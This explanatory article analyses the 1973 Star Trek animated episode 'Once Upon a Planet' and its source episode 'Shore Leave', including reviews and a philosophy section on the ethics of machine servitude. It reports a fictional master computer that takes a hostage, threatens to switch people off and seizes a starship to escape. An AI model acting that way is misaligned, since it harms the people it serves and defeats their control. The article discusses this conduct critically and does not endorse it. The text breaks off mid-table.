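# "Once Upon a Planet" (1973): the Star Trek animated episode about a servant computer's revolt

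## What is "Once Upon a Planet", and what story does it continue?

"Once Upon a Planet" is a half-hour episode of *Star Trek: The Animated Series*, the cartoon that continued the 1960s science fiction series *Star Trek*. NBC first broadcast it on 3 November 1973. The crew of the starship *Enterprise* return for a holiday to a planet whose machinery turns visitors' thoughts into physical attractions, and find that the Keeper, the humanoid who looked after it, has died. The master computer that runs the planet has come to resent serving guests. It takes one of the crew hostage and seizes the ship to leave the planet, but the crew persuade it to stop.

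The story centers on six crew members. James T. Kirk is the captain. Spock, his first officer, is half human and half Vulcan. Vulcans prize logic over feeling. Leonard McCoy is the ship's doctor, Sulu the helmsman and Montgomery Scott the chief engineer. Uhura, the communications officer, is taken hostage.

### The planet in "Shore Leave"

The planet comes from "Shore Leave", a live-action Star Trek episode that the science fiction writer Theodore Sturgeon wrote and NBC showed on 29 December 1966. The critic and novelist Keith DeCandido recounts the plot in detail in *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2015). After three months in space the crew need a rest, and they find a green, quiet world with no animals. McCoy thinks it is like something out of *Alice in Wonderland*. Then a human-sized white rabbit in a waistcoat hurries past him, with a girl in a pinafore some way behind. Sulu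 finds an antique revolver on the ground, of a kind he has always wanted for his collection. Kirk tells McCoy about Finnegan, a practical joker who tormented him at the Academy, and soon afterwards Finnegan turns up and punches him.

A device that DeCandido likens to a cheap radio antenna tracks the visitors and reads their thoughts. Machinery under the surface makes whatever they have thought of and delivers it within moments. From orbit, Spock detects an underground energy field that is draining the ship's power and disrupting its communications. Later he examines a body and finds that it has the same cell structure as the trees and grass. Reactor's *Shore Leave* (2009) quotes him telling Kirk that the plants, animals and people are all "multi-cellular castings" that act exactly like the real thing.

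The machinery responds to thoughts, whether or not anyone wants them to come true. Lieutenant Rodriguez thinks of a tiger and one appears. Tonia Barrows, the captain's yeoman, daydreams about Don Juan, who attacks her with a dagger. She then finds a princess's gown hanging ready for her and puts it on, and McCoy tells her that a princess has nothing to fear with a brave knight to protect her. An armoured horseman charges them. McCoy stands his ground because he thinks the horseman is a hallucination and can't hurt him, but the horseman's lance kills him.

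Kirk shoots the knight with Sulu's revolver, and both bodies vanish while a warplane distracts the landing party. Kirk finally orders everyone to stand still and think of nothing. The Keeper, whom this episode calls the Caretaker, then appears and explains that the planet is an amusement park where nothing that happens is permanent. McCoy returns, repaired and cheerful, with two chorus dancers he remembers from another world.

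The park's weapons work, and visitors come to no lasting harm only because someone or something collects the casualties and mends them. If the repairs stopped, the same equipment would kill people even if it made its attractions exactly as before. The sequel depends heavily on this need for repairs.

"Shore Leave" never says who or what does the collecting. The Keeper tells Kirk that humans are not ready to understand his people. Although Kirk's mission is to seek out new life, he lets the matter drop and sends his crew down to enjoy themselves. Reviewers have criticized this. DeCandido finds it inconsistent with the Starfleet of earlier episodes, which valued meeting strangers and opening relations with them. Eugene Myers, one of the two reviewers in the Reactor piece, calls the refusal a cop-out. TrekToday would expect Kirk to want to know who these beings are and why they provide such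 a service, given the vast underground factory that McCoy saw while he was "dead".

Those complaints concern the builders, but the episode also never establishes who or what runs the machinery. It shows an antenna, a factory and a host who speaks of "us", which suggests that a living people runs the park and controls the equipment. But something has to sort through the thoughts of several visitors at once, choose which ones to build, direct the results to the right person and have the bodies collected. A staff of aliens could do that, as could a mindless mechanism or a machine that thinks. The power drain is also unexplained. It has stopped by the time the Keeper finishes explaining himself, which suggests that he could control it, but he gives no reason why an amusement park should cripple its guests' ship. The drain does show that the planet's equipment could affect a ship in orbit in the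 1966 episode, seven years before the one in which the master computer uses it to take the *Enterprise*.

Sturgeon's original outline was odder, according to Reactor, which cites a reference book called *The Star Trek Compendium*. The planet was a thousand years old, completely automated and unattended. Mechanical arms dragged McCoy underground. Kirk got his people out by concentrating on the wish to know everything, and the Keeper then appeared and answered his questions. If the planet really was unattended, the Keeper looks very much like another casting, made because Kirk wanted answers, though this is an inference from a short summary.

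Two producers, Gene L. Coon and *Star Trek* creator Gene Roddenberry, then rewrote the script heavily because, according to DeCandido, Sturgeon's draft was too fantastical and would have cost too much to film. According to *The Filming of "Shore Leave"*, a book extract from Jacobs Brown Media Group, an NBC executive wanted less fantasy. Roddenberry wrote Coon a memo to that effect before going on holiday, but never had it delivered. He found it on his own desk on 19 October 1966, the morning filming began, and rushed to the location to fix the script. It is unclear when the unattended planet was dropped from the story, but such a disorderly rewrite was likely to leave loose ends.

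### The animated series

NBC cancelled the live-action *Star Trek* in 1969, but repeats kept it popular. In 1973 the animation studio Filmation brought it back for NBC's Saturday mornings. The 22 episodes, each under 25 minutes long, ran until October 1974. Roddenberry had insisted on creative control. He wanted *Star Trek* and "not a stereotype kids' cartoon show", he said in an interview reprinted in Cartoon Research's *Animation Anecdotes*. D.C. Fontana, the story editor, later told an interviewer that the scripts had morals and subplots, and that viewers could see "an awful lot of story in those 22 minutes", TrekToday reported.

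Most of the original actors supplied the voices: William Shatner as Kirk, Leonard Nimoy as Spock, DeForest Kelley as McCoy, Nichelle Nichols as Uhura, George Takei as Sulu and James Doohan as Scott. To save money, Filmation had planned to leave out Nichols and Takei. Majel Barrett, another member of the original cast, would have voiced Uhura, who is the hostage in "Once Upon a Planet", and Doohan would have voiced Sulu. Nimoy reportedly refused to play Spock unless Nichols and Takei were hired, because Uhura and Sulu were proof of the ethnic diversity of the 23rd century, and the studio hired them both.

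Doohan still voices several characters. DeCandido's review of the sequel, Reactor's *Once Upon a Planet*, credits him with Scott, the master computer, the White Rabbit and Arex, the ship's three-armed navigator. He therefore voices both sides when Scott and Arex struggle to keep the *Enterprise* out of the computer's control. Nichols also voices Alice. Barrett plays the Queen of Hearts and M'Ress, a feline officer who takes over communications while Uhura is a prisoner.

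Hal Sutherland directed the episode, as he did the whole first season, and Chuck Menville and Len Janson, who both came from animation, wrote it. According to Daily Star Trek News' *Today in Star Trek history* (2022), Menville moved from Louisiana to Los Angeles at nineteen and got a job at Disney, where he was an assistant on *The Jungle Book*. He did not love the studio and turned to writing with Janson, his friend. In the 1960s the two made short comedies using pixilation, a technique in which live actors hold a pose for each frame of film, so that they seem to move like puppets. One of these shorts, *Stop Look and Listen*, earned an Academy Award nomination. "Once Upon a Planet" was their first assignment for the series. Their second, "The Practical Joker", also has a misbehaving computer, this time the ship's own.

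Animation suited the planet because Menville and Janson could ask for pterodactyls, a giant cat and a two-headed dragon. The makers of the live-action "Shore Leave" had to find or hire whatever the crew imagined, and an elephant they had planned for never reached the screen. Licklider (2024), in *Once Upon a Planet*, considers this the best-looking episode of the series up to that point, which he credits partly to Menville's background. He is less happy with the story. He thinks the trouble with the computer gets too little time, and he is uncomfortable that the show's one black character is the person the computer treats as a slave. DeCandido also thinks the computer gets too little attention, but he does not blame the running time. He argues that the episode dawdles over an establishing shot and the malfunctions aboard the ship, then explains the computer's reasons all at once.

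The danger in "Shore Leave" (1966) was a misunderstanding, which the Keeper ended by explaining what the planet was for. The crew now know this, so, as DeCandido points out, the planet can threaten them again only if it has gone wrong. For the sequel, Menville and Janson therefore killed off the Keeper and left the planet's machinery in charge, with a mind and grievances of its own. The Keeper's epitaph, quoted in Trekipedia's *Once Upon a Planet (Episode)*, begins "Last of his race, ceased to function", so there are no other builders to appeal to.

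In the episode, Spock remarks that *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* was a favourite of his mother, Amanda, who often read it to him. Daily Star Trek News notes that a much later series, *Star Trek: Discovery*, confirmed this in the episode "Context Is for Kings".

### Sturgeon's sequel and Foster's novella

Before Menville and Janson, Sturgeon had worked on a sequel while the live-action series was still running. DeCandido describes it as a pitch that nobody developed. Memory Alpha, the fan-maintained *Star Trek* encyclopedia, lists it as "Shore Leave II" and gives a slightly different account, citing the production history *These Are the Voyages*. In that account, Roddenberry gave Sturgeon the assignment in March 1968, and the project went no further than an outline dated 24 April. Sturgeon reportedly wrote slowly and had little feel for television drama, and Roddenberry had had enough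 of "baby-sitting writers".

It is unknown whether any of it reached the cartoon. DeCandido raises the possibility in both of his reviews, and in the earlier one he includes Sturgeon's first draft of "Shore Leave". A planet that runs unattended is close to what Sturgeon first imagined, and Roddenberry both commissioned the sequel and controlled the animated series, so the outline could have been available. But the resemblance is too general to be strong evidence, because a writer who needed the planet to go wrong might well have thought of removing its Keeper without any help.

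The novelist Alan Dean Foster adapted the animated scripts into a series of paperbacks, and "Once Upon a Planet" opens the third, *Star Trek Log Three*, which Ballantine published in 1975. Worlds Without End's *Star Trek Log Three* lists it as a novella that begins on page 1, with the next story starting on page 85. The episode runs under 25 minutes, and Foster uses some of the extra space to describe the journey. Rafeeq O., a reader reviewing the book on Goodreads' page for *Star Trek: Log Three*, quotes a passage in which the ship's efficiency has fallen by twenty-two percent before it arrives, because the crew are too busy planning their fantasies to do their jobs.

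Foster also describes the machinery more definitely than "Shore Leave" does. The same reader quotes his description of a planet "programmed long ago by some unknown but highly advanced alien race", with mind-reading devices and factories, so in this version the park has run on a program from the start. The reader's own summary adds that the fun lasts until the central computer "no longer seems to be protecting the revelers from danger". If that summary is faithful to Foster, the computer's job had included keeping the guests alive, which would explain what "Shore Leave" left unexplained about McCoy's repair.

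The book probably has less to offer on the computer's motives. Another Goodreads reviewer, Rich Meyer, understands that Foster worked from the shooting scripts without watching the episodes. A third, Tim Ristow, had seen all three episodes in the volume and found few additions and little new dialogue.

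## Why does the computer rebel, and how does it try to escape?

The master computer explains itself in two scenes, first to Uhura while it holds her underground and then to Kirk and Spock near the end. Put in order, its reasoning runs like this:

| What the master computer holds | Kind of claim | Is it true in the story? |
|---|---|---|
| It has spent its existence amusing visitors, which is servitude. | Grievance | It has done the work. Whether that makes it a slave is open to argument. |
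| It has grown beyond this work and wants something else. | Grievance and wish | Apparently yes. |
| The Keeper is dead, so it can do as it likes. | A fact, and a conclusion about permission | He is dead. |
| Machines are superior to living beings, so machines must rule the galaxy. | A value judgement, and an error of fact drawn from it | Machines do not rule the galaxy. |
| A starship is a living sky machine and its crew are its slaves. | Error of fact | No. People build starships and run them. |
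| It should take the ship and find its brother computers. | Wish | The plan rests on both errors. |

Heinrich and Doux (2021), in *Star Trek The Animated Series*, attribute the revolt to "a fundamental misunderstanding" about people and their ships and to "some serious job burnout". The burnout doesn't depend on the misunderstanding. If the computer learned that people run starships, it would still be tired of its job and the Keeper would still be dead, but it would no longer have a reason to expect a galaxy full of machines like itself.

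### How it could get ships so wrong

John Hamer, in Ex Astris Scientia's *The Animated Series (TAS) Season 1 Guest Reviews*, objects that the episode never explains where the computer got its false beliefs. The complaint is fair, but we can reconstruct a plausible explanation. The master computer can't travel, so it knows the rest of the galaxy only through the ships that arrive in orbit. Each is an enormous machine that crosses the space between stars. Small living things come down from it, stay for a while, then go back up and spend their days tending it. A computer that had never seen people build a ship could easily conclude that the ship was the traveller and the people were its staff.

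The computer reads minds, and Hamer notes that it uses this ability to block Uhura's plans before she can carry them out. It could therefore have learned from any engineer on leave that people build starships. It may have missed this because its equipment looked only for wishes, and people on leave wish for things like tigers and antique revolvers. Or perhaps it also found their orders, sense of duty and worry about the ship, which might look like servitude from outside. Both explanations are guesses.

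Uhura could correct the computer, but it doesn't trust her judgment. Doux dislikes the moment when it tells her that her "master" is a sky machine and that her intelligence is lower than it had assessed. If it lowers its assessment because she doesn't recognize herself in its description, no crew member can ever correct it, since it would treat anyone's denial of being a slave as a sign of low intelligence.

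The computer's own history should also have made it doubt that machines rule living beings, since it took direction from a living Keeper and entertained living guests. But it may have believed it was working for other machines. In DeCandido's recap, it says it provided amusement for the sky machines that came by. On that reading, the sky machines were its customers and the guests were their slaves, which would make looking after the guests more galling.

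### The Keeper's death

In DeCandido's account, Sulu finds the Keeper's tomb, but according to Trekipedia, Kirk does. The inscription dates the death to the fifth day of the twelfth moon, in the planet's year 7009. An outsider can't tell from this how long ago the Keeper died, but the Keeper was alive on the crew's first visit, so the computer can't have been on its own for very long.

The Keeper was the last of his race, so someone else must have buried him and cut the gravestone. The master computer is the obvious candidate, and the inscription fits, since "ceased to function" is how one describes a broken machine. Great Books Guy (2023) quotes the same phrase in the answer to a question about what happened to the Keeper: "He was old. He ceased to function." Spock sensibly warns that the marker may be untrustworthy, because the planet manufactures fakes, but the answer agrees with the inscription.

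Accounts of the episode differ on how the Keeper's death affected the computer. In TrekCore's *Episode Guest Characters*, the computer became self-aware and displeased with a life of service when the Keeper died. In DeCandido's version, it had already grown and evolved until it no longer wanted the work, and the Keeper's death left it free to stop. Hamer's view is closer to TrekCore's. He thinks the episode implies that the computer was content to obey the Keeper and started jumping to conclusions only after his death.

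DeCandido is probably closer, because he is summarizing the computer's own speech to Kirk and Spock, while TrekCore's entry is a short character note. But the speech doesn't settle the timing, since a mind might develop slowly and discover wants of its own only after nobody was left to give it orders. The timing affects how we judge the Keeper. If the computer was already unhappy while he was alive, he was keeping a thinking being at work it disliked, and the crew's first holiday relied on that unwilling work.

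### The attack and the hostage

The crew know none of this when they arrive. Ex Astris Scientia's main review, *The Animated Series (TAS) Season 1*, calls their return careless because the planet is still essentially unexplored and they have only the Keeper's promise that it is harmless.

McCoy, Sulu and Uhura go down first by transporter, which moves people between the ship and the ground. They see Alice and the White Rabbit again. Sulu wanders off to look at plants, Uhura sings beside a lake, and McCoy wishes for a mansion of the old American South and gets one. Then the Queen of Hearts appears and shouts "Off with his head!", and her playing-card guards chase McCoy with spears. He calls for an emergency return, and the transporter brings him and Sulu back to the ship.

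Uhura is not with them because a hovering robot has taken her communicator, the hand-held radio she would have used to call for help, and carried her underground. According to Ex Astris Scientia's main review, the robot seizes her as she tries to save McCoy. Heinrich says it grabs her during her singing practice, which may just be a looser description of the same scene.

In a vast control room, the computer tells Uhura that the *Enterprise* has enslaved her. Licklider, Heinrich and Doux are all uncomfortable with this. Hamer points out that McCoy conjured up a plantation house and admired it a few minutes earlier, four centuries after the American Civil War ended slavery, and this makes the scene worse. Menville and Janson may not have noticed the connection. Heinrich assumes they meant well and wanted to give Uhura more to do.

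According to TrekCore, the computer took Uhura to keep the crew busy while it seized the ship. Her capture does have that effect. Kirk, Spock, McCoy and Sulu all go down to search for her, so the *Enterprise* loses its captain, first officer and helmsman just before the computer starts taking control of it. She makes less sense as a bargaining counter. A hostage is useful only if someone wants her back, and Ex Astris Scientia's main review says that the computer considers the sky machine's slaves worthless. The computer could still suppose that a ship would want its property returned, but it would then be threatening the ship it hopes to travel in.

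The search party would give the computer four more prisoners, but it tells Uhura that it doesn't need any more hostages and will "turn off" the newcomers. Reviewers disagree about its motive. Licklider thinks it wants to free the crews from their machine masters and sees powering them down, which means killing them, as freedom. He thinks it plans the same for Uhura. The Craggus (2024), a review site, says it treats the crew as a threat to its autonomy. The simplest reading is that it regards them as surplus equipment, since one hostage is enough and its talk of switching people off resembles the wording about the Keeper on the gravestone. If it wanted to free them, it would hardly consider first whether it needed more hostages. The Craggus's reading is harder to dismiss once Kirk is on the planet looking for Uhura, but the Queen of Hearts attacked McCoy before anyone had threatened anything.

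### Whose monsters are they?

Pterodactyls, a giant cat and a two-headed, fire-breathing dragon pursue the search party. In "Shore Leave", such creatures came from visitors' thoughts. Theme Ontology's *Once Upon a Planet*, an entry in a catalogue of story themes, likewise says that the machinery, untended since the Keeper's death, is building dangerous images from the crew's thoughts. TrekToday's synopsis blames the computer, which "has made fantasy run amok". Reflections on Film and Television's *Saturday Morning Cult-TV Blogging* (2013) reports that Kirk says the landing party didn't create these creatures. The reviewer concludes that they must be existing amusements, present more or less at random, and dismisses them as padding.

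The dialogue gives some support to both sides. Spock advises everyone to monitor their thoughts so as not to give the planet anything to use against them, which makes sense only if it is still reading their minds. It plainly is, because when McCoy grumbles at Sulu, asking whether he wants a sign pointing the way, such signs appear. But when the pterodactyls arrive, Spock asks, "Was anyone considering the subject of pterodactyls?" He would hardly need to ask if one of the party had obviously just thought of them.

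Most likely the old mechanism still answers visitors' thoughts and the computer now adds ideas of its own. That would explain the signs and Kirk's remark. The monsters would also be less random than Reflections on Film and Television supposes, since a computer that has said it will turn four people off has a clear reason to create a dragon. Some smaller details are still disputed. For instance, nobody has established whose idea the Queen of Hearts was, and McCoy could have had *Alice* in mind after meeting Alice and the White Rabbit again.

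### Taking the Enterprise

The landing party soon loses contact with the ship. On board, Scott finds that the transporter no longer works and the shuttle bay doors won't open, so the crew can't reach the people below. Then the *Enterprise* leaves orbit by itself. Scott and Arex work out that the planet's computer is experimenting to learn how to control the ship.

Arex interrupts the lesson by locking the navigational controls into manual so that the computer can't steer. This holds it off for a while. According to Hamer, the computer then shuts off the artificial gravity. If this is a response to Arex, it is a clever one, because the crew can't easily use manual controls while drifting away from them. The crew strap themselves in with seat belts, which Ex Astris Scientia's main review notes the bridge has suddenly acquired. The scene was new to *Star Trek*, and Hamer thinks the live-action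 series could not have managed it.

While trying to restore the gravity, Scott discovers that a new ship's computer is under construction. DeCandido's recap doesn't explain what it is for. Presumably the master computer, which fills the inside of a planet, can't board a starship and is building a computer it can move into. If so, the jammed doors and the wandering course were preparation for this escape.

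The master computer's method of escape fits poorly with its beliefs. It thinks the *Enterprise* is alive, which should make the ship one of the brother machines it longs to meet, yet it overrides the ship's controls, flies it around for practice and builds it a new computer. If the ship were alive, the master computer would be guilty of the same mistreatment it accuses its visitors of. It also spends long enough in the *Enterprise*'s systems that it should have noticed the ship's own computer takes orders from the crew.

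### Spock plays dead

With the surface party cut off, Kirk remembers how the planet repaired McCoy on their first visit. If it still collects casualties, they could use one to get inside. Spock volunteers, saying he is stronger than the others and might be able to tamper with the computer once inside. Even McCoy agrees. He injects Spock with melenex, a drug that knocks him out and turns him an unhealthy color.

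The plan works. The robot that took Uhura's communicator comes for Spock, and Kirk dives into the opening after them. McCoy and Sulu are too late to follow and are left on the surface with the two-headed dragon. Spock recovers underground, and he and Kirk soon stand before the master computer with Uhura.

The ruse should have failed, because Kirk, McCoy and Sulu all knew that Spock was only drugged, and the computer had been reading Uhura's plans from her mind. It probably worked because the machinery collects the injured automatically, without the computer's attention. The computer might instead have seen through the trick and let Spock in anyway, but it had little to gain by admitting the one member of the party who had come to interfere with it. The computer can send a robot to kidnap someone, but the same robot goes back to picking up the wounded when left alone, so the revolt has changed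 what the computer wants without changing everything its machinery does.

An automatic routine would explain the rescue as well as the kinder interpretation, in which the computer still feels some obligation to injured visitors and has never wholly given up serving them. The kinder interpretation would make the computer's later change of heart less sudden, but it fits poorly with the announcement that it will turn the landing party off.

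Either way, the threat on the surface may have been less deadly than it looked. If the dragon had caught Sulu, the robots would presumably have taken him below and healed him, unless the computer stopped them. Scott and the others aboard the *Enterprise* had no such protection.

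## How is the revolt ended, and does the argument hold?

Kirk, Spock and Uhura end the revolt by talking to the master computer while Scott is still trying to restore the *Enterprise*'s gravity. In DeCandido's recap, they first explain that people built the starships, so the crew can't be the ships' slaves. The computer has trouble with this because it is sure that machines rule the galaxy, which the crew deny. Finally, they tell it that it can learn more by staying where it is and letting the galaxy come to it. In TrekCore's account, Kirk makes this last argument, saying that if the computer offers a hospitable planet, other ships and crews will seek it out. The computer finds no fault with his logic.

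According to the recap on TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia, the crew also persuade the computer that no other computer in the galaxy could measure up to it, and that it need only ask for the dignity due to an intelligent being. DeCandido and TrekCore report neither point.

The computer agrees to receive visitors again if it gets more intelligent conversation. Spock is happy to provide it, and admits that this is close to his own idea of a fantasy holiday. Kirk tells M'Ress that shore parties can come down. DeCandido's recap ends with McCoy and Sulu sharing a picnic on the surface with the *Alice* characters and the dragon that had been chasing them.

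### What the computer gets

The explanation about who builds starships is true, and it removes the reason for the theft. If people build ships, the *Enterprise* isn't a fellow machine with slaves aboard, and the computer has no evidence that machines rule anything. But the computer could reasonably resent its work more than before. It had thought its guests belonged to machines, and now it learns that people build machines to carry them, and that it has spent its existence entertaining those people.

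The work had also been thankless. The computer made amusements for every passing visitor and then, as TV Tropes notes, had to tear them down again. It apparently got nothing in return until Spock talked with it.

If the crew do say that no other computer could measure up to this one, their claim is doubtful. DeCandido's list of *Star Trek*'s thinking machines includes some that Kirk's crew had already met, such as Mudd's robots. Perhaps none of those could match a computer that runs a planet, but the master computer might have liked to find that out for itself. Kirk offers it the company of tourists, although it had wanted to meet its brother computers.

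The computer had read the minds of earlier tourists and still concluded that their ships owned them, so more visitors wouldn't necessarily teach it much. Conversation might, because someone can tell the computer that it is wrong. By making conversation its condition, the computer fills this gap in Kirk's argument, and I think Spock's company is worth more to it than all the visitors Kirk predicts. But Spock will leave with the ship. The computer will expect more conversations after his, and nobody can promise that the next crew will want to spend their holiday discussing philosophy with it.

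That leaves the complaint about servitude. Heinrich jokes that the crew's solution is for the computer to do more of the job it is sick of, "but call it research". He is right about the work, since the computer goes back to building whatever its guests think of, though with a better reason and one concession. None of the three recaps mentions a right to turn a guest away, stop work or leave. The closest is the advice in TV Tropes that the computer need only ask for dignity, but such a request can be refused.

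This omission would matter more if anyone could force the computer to work. The Keeper is dead, and the computer controls the planet's machinery and, during the negotiation, a starship. It can stop making attractions if it likes. But it can't leave without help, and nobody offers to take it anywhere or put it in touch with another machine.

The crew don't get much assurance either. Doux can't believe that they talk the computer out of it and everything is suddenly fine, and thinks someone should close the planet for renovation. That reaction is fair, because only a few minutes after the computer meant to switch the landing party off, Kirk trusts its word and sends more people down. There is no new Keeper, and nobody inspects the equipment.

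The crew do have one reason for confidence, because the computer now wants visitors, who will stop coming if it hurts them. But this protects guests only as long as the computer enjoys their company, and it doesn't protect them from accidents. McCoy survived the knight's lance in "Shore Leave" because the planet repaired him. Kirk doesn't ask whether the repairs are still reliable, although Spock's rescue suggests that the robots at least still collect the injured.

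### Is it a bad ending?

DeCandido calls the crew's argument "weak and incomplete and specious" and says the computer accepts it only because the episode is running out of time. "Incomplete" is right, for the reasons above. "Specious" seems too harsh for the first part, since the computer was acting on false beliefs and the crew corrected them. The next step is weak, because showing the computer that it has no reason to steal a ship doesn't show that it should go back to running an amusement park. It could have released the *Enterprise*, sent everyone home and spent its time thinking instead.

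The computer's quick change of mind is also hard to explain. When Uhura was its only prisoner, it told her that she was less intelligent than it had supposed, yet it now believes her, Kirk and Spock when they say that people are not their ships' slaves. It might have checked their story against what it had found in the *Enterprise*'s systems, but that is a guess, and DeCandido's explanation about the running time is more likely.

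Licklider has a different objection. He thinks Kirk is passive for most of the episode and dislikes seeing him resolve the crisis at the end.

Other reviewers are happier with the ending. *Star Trek 089* (2007), a review on Siskoid's blog, expresses surprise that Kirk doesn't blow the computer up, given his record, but concludes that "the ending works". The Craggus finds the resolution clichéd but satisfying, because diplomacy and understanding prevail over violence. It also describes the computer as embracing a new role as a benevolent caretaker. If so, the computer has inherited the Keeper's position and now runs the park for itself, which would be a real change in its standing even though its daily work is the same. The recaps don't mention any such appointment, though the position is vacant and there is no other candidate.

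I think the best thing about the ending is that the computer bargains. It sets terms, and the crew meet them. On their first visit, they didn't know there was anyone to bargain with. Nobody dies, and the computer keeps its mind and memories.

There is a less flattering way to see the picnic. The philosopher Steve Petersen, who writes about the ethics of machine servants, observes in *Designing People to Serve* that robot fiction almost always plays on a tension between the fantasy of having intelligent servants and the guilt of suspecting that this would be slavery. The observation fits this episode well, because the crew discover that their holiday depends on a thinking being that hated the work, and within minutes they are enjoying the same holiday with a clear conscience.

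### Uhura's argument

Uhura argues, as Heinrich reports it, that serving someone is fine if you have agreed to it willingly. This is the most direct answer anyone gives to the complaint about servitude, in which the computer has confused serving with being owned. It is also a sound defence of her own position, since she chose to serve on the *Enterprise*.

But the argument also counts against the way the planet was run, because nothing suggests that anyone asked the computer whether it wanted to entertain visitors. If agreement separates service from slavery, the computer had good grounds for its grievance, even though it was wrong about starships. By Uhura's principle, the crew should now ask it, and to some extent they do. In the final conversation, the computer agrees to the work on a condition of its own, which is closer to willing service than anything it had before.

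Heinrich finds it "beyond cringey and awkward" to hear this argument from the only woman of color in the show. He doesn't fault Menville and Janson's intentions, but thinks somebody should have noticed and let her take the lead the following week instead. Doux thinks Uhura had better material in "The Lorelei Signal", an earlier episode of the series in which she takes command of the *Enterprise*. Licklider complains that the computer calls Uhura a slave several times and that Nichols can do little but work with the lines she has. He sees Uhura as a damsel in distress whose job is to pass information to the audience until Kirk arrives, and would have preferred a subplot that she led.

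The scene is uncomfortable because defenders of American slavery often claimed that enslaved people were content to serve. Uhura's claim is different: she denies, rightly, that she is a slave at all. But a viewer in 1973 or now would still see a Black woman explaining to an angry captor that service can be perfectly all right. Any of the other officers could have made the same point without that association.

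Some reviewers welcome Uhura's part in the story. In his review for Reflections on Film and Television, John Kenneth Muir calls it a rare starring role and finds it refreshing that she is the "prime-mover" of the story's learning arc. The Craggus admires her calm and quick thinking. Den of Geek's *Nichelle Nichols' Best Uhura Moments* includes the episode among its ten examples of Uhura getting a chance to shine, mainly because it gets her off the bridge. The article is critical of the episode overall and notes that her attempt to talk sense into the computer fails.

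These judgements are compatible. The live-action series had so often limited Uhura to opening hailing frequencies that being kidnapped and arguing at length counted as a good part. Muir's praise is a little generous, though. Uhura starts educating the computer, but it doesn't change its mind until Kirk and Spock are present, and TrekCore credits Kirk alone with persuading it.

### Can willing service be wrong?

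Uhura's principle is that agreement makes service acceptable. Philosophers dispute whether agreement would be enough for a machine, since whoever builds it might also decide what it wants. Two papers set out the main positions, though neither discusses "Once Upon a Planet".

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends "engineered robot servitude", which means building and employing artificial persons designed to want to do work that humans find unpleasant. He assumes that such robots would matter morally as much as we do and that enslaving them would be wrong. But he argues that slavery requires forcing someone to work against their will, and that a robot built to love laundry does it willingly. He compares the robot to a retriever bred to enjoy fetching, which isn't wronged by being allowed to fetch and might be wronged by being stopped.

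The usual reply is that if this is permissible, it should also be permissible to engineer humans who enjoy menial work, like the Deltas in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Most people find that repulsive. Petersen agrees that it seems wrong but thinks it is surprisingly hard to find a reason that also applies to making the robots. Perhaps the Deltas miss out on a richer life, but a laundry robot could never have had one. It would otherwise not exist, and Petersen doesn't think that adding a contented launderer makes the world worse.

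Petersen sets two limits, and both bear on the master computer. The first concerns robots that reason their way out of wanting their work. He thinks this would be hard for a well-designed robot but possible, much as priests can reason their way out of sex. Forcing such a robot to keep working would be slavery, and it would be free to leave. The master computer is in this position if it was once content and then outgrew the job. So even a defender of robot servants would have to say it was entitled to stop, though he wouldn't have to approve of the kidnapping.

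The second limit is that the desire to serve must be there from the start. Petersen thinks it is plainly wrong to alter an existing person's desires against their will to make them servile. Spock went underground partly hoping to tamper with the computer. If he had made it enjoy its work again, the holiday could have gone ahead without negotiation, but on Petersen's view that would have wronged the computer. Kirk leaves its desires alone and gives it reasons, which it can reject.

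It also matters whether the crew's reasons were honest. If the computer agreed to stay partly because the crew told it that no other machine was worth meeting, and they had grounds to doubt this, its agreement counts for less. Similarly, a person who takes a job after being misled about the alternatives hasn't made an informed choice.

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that there is something wrong with creating willing servants even if they are happy, uncoerced and free to leave. His objection is about autonomy. The servants he has in mind want only to serve, so all their desires derive from someone else's. They want to vacuum, for example, because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares them to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. She may be willing, but she doesn't fully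 recognize her own worth. An artificial servant of this kind would be worse off in that respect, because the wife has at least some desires of her own.

Bales also objects to how such servants come to exist. Everyone gets some desires from outside causes, such as biology and parents, but Bales argues that the makers of a willing servant treat it as a tool by shaping its desires to make it useful to them. To answer the objection that the servant would otherwise not exist, he cites a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. Bales thinks this is wrong even if the child's life is better than no life.

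His argument depends on contested assumptions, which he states openly. He assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's relations with others and partly on how they came to have their desires. Someone who thinks only the servant's present state of mind matters can reject those assumptions, and the argument with them. Bales also worries that he may be projecting human needs onto machines. Petersen urges caution too, because people who stand to gain from robot servants will be tempted to find excuses for having them.

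The master computer wants to travel, learn and meet its own kind, and none of these desires comes from a guest, so it isn't a willing servant in Bales's sense. If its builders meant it to want nothing but service, they failed. Bales's criticism would therefore apply more to them than to Kirk, and he says his paper is about creating such beings, not about how to treat them once they exist.

His account still helps explain what the settlement changes. The computer acts on another person's wish when it makes a tiger because someone has thought of one, whereas it asked for its philosophical talks with Spock. Bales allows that a machine could serve people to some extent and keep its autonomy if it had a wide enough range of other desires and could revise them. The computer has such desires, but the agreement provides for only one of them, and only while it has someone like Spock to talk to.

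## Is this the usual Star Trek story of a rebellious machine?

Most reviewers think it is, and they mark it down for that. DeCandido gives the episode 4 out of 10 and says that *Star Trek* has used this story many times. Muir calls it "just average, familiar old Star Trek". Doux suggests two and a half out of four, and Heinrich five out of ten. The Craggus also gives it a 5 and describes the computer's wish for independence as "a trope bolted on to a retread". The lowest mark is a 2 from Ex Astris Scientia's main review, which gives a 9 to "Yesteryear", the best-regarded episode of the same season.

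The Craggus and Muir disagree about what the episode repeats. The Craggus objects mostly that the second visit to the planet is so much like the first, while Muir finds the story of a world run by a computer familiar.

Siskoid's more favorable review sums up the episode as "Shore Leave + The Changeling" but finds it "rather original" and rates it higher for rewatching than "Shore Leave". Star Trek Fan Companion (2015) also says that this sequel, unlike the others in the series, tells a new story. The A.V. Club gave the whole animated series a B+ in 2010 but did not judge this episode separately.

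DeCandido gave "Once Upon a Planet" the same mark, a 4, as "The Changeling", an earlier episode with the same formula. He gave only a 2 to "The Return of the Archons", where he thinks the formula began.

### Kirk's earlier machines

In the live-action series, Kirk talked three computers into destroying themselves or shutting down. The table compares them with the master computer and with the *Enterprise*'s computer in a later animated episode.

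| Machine | What it wants | How it sees people | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landru (1967) | Peace and order on its planet | Parts of one "body", with outsiders as a disease | Accepts that it is doing harm, and explodes |
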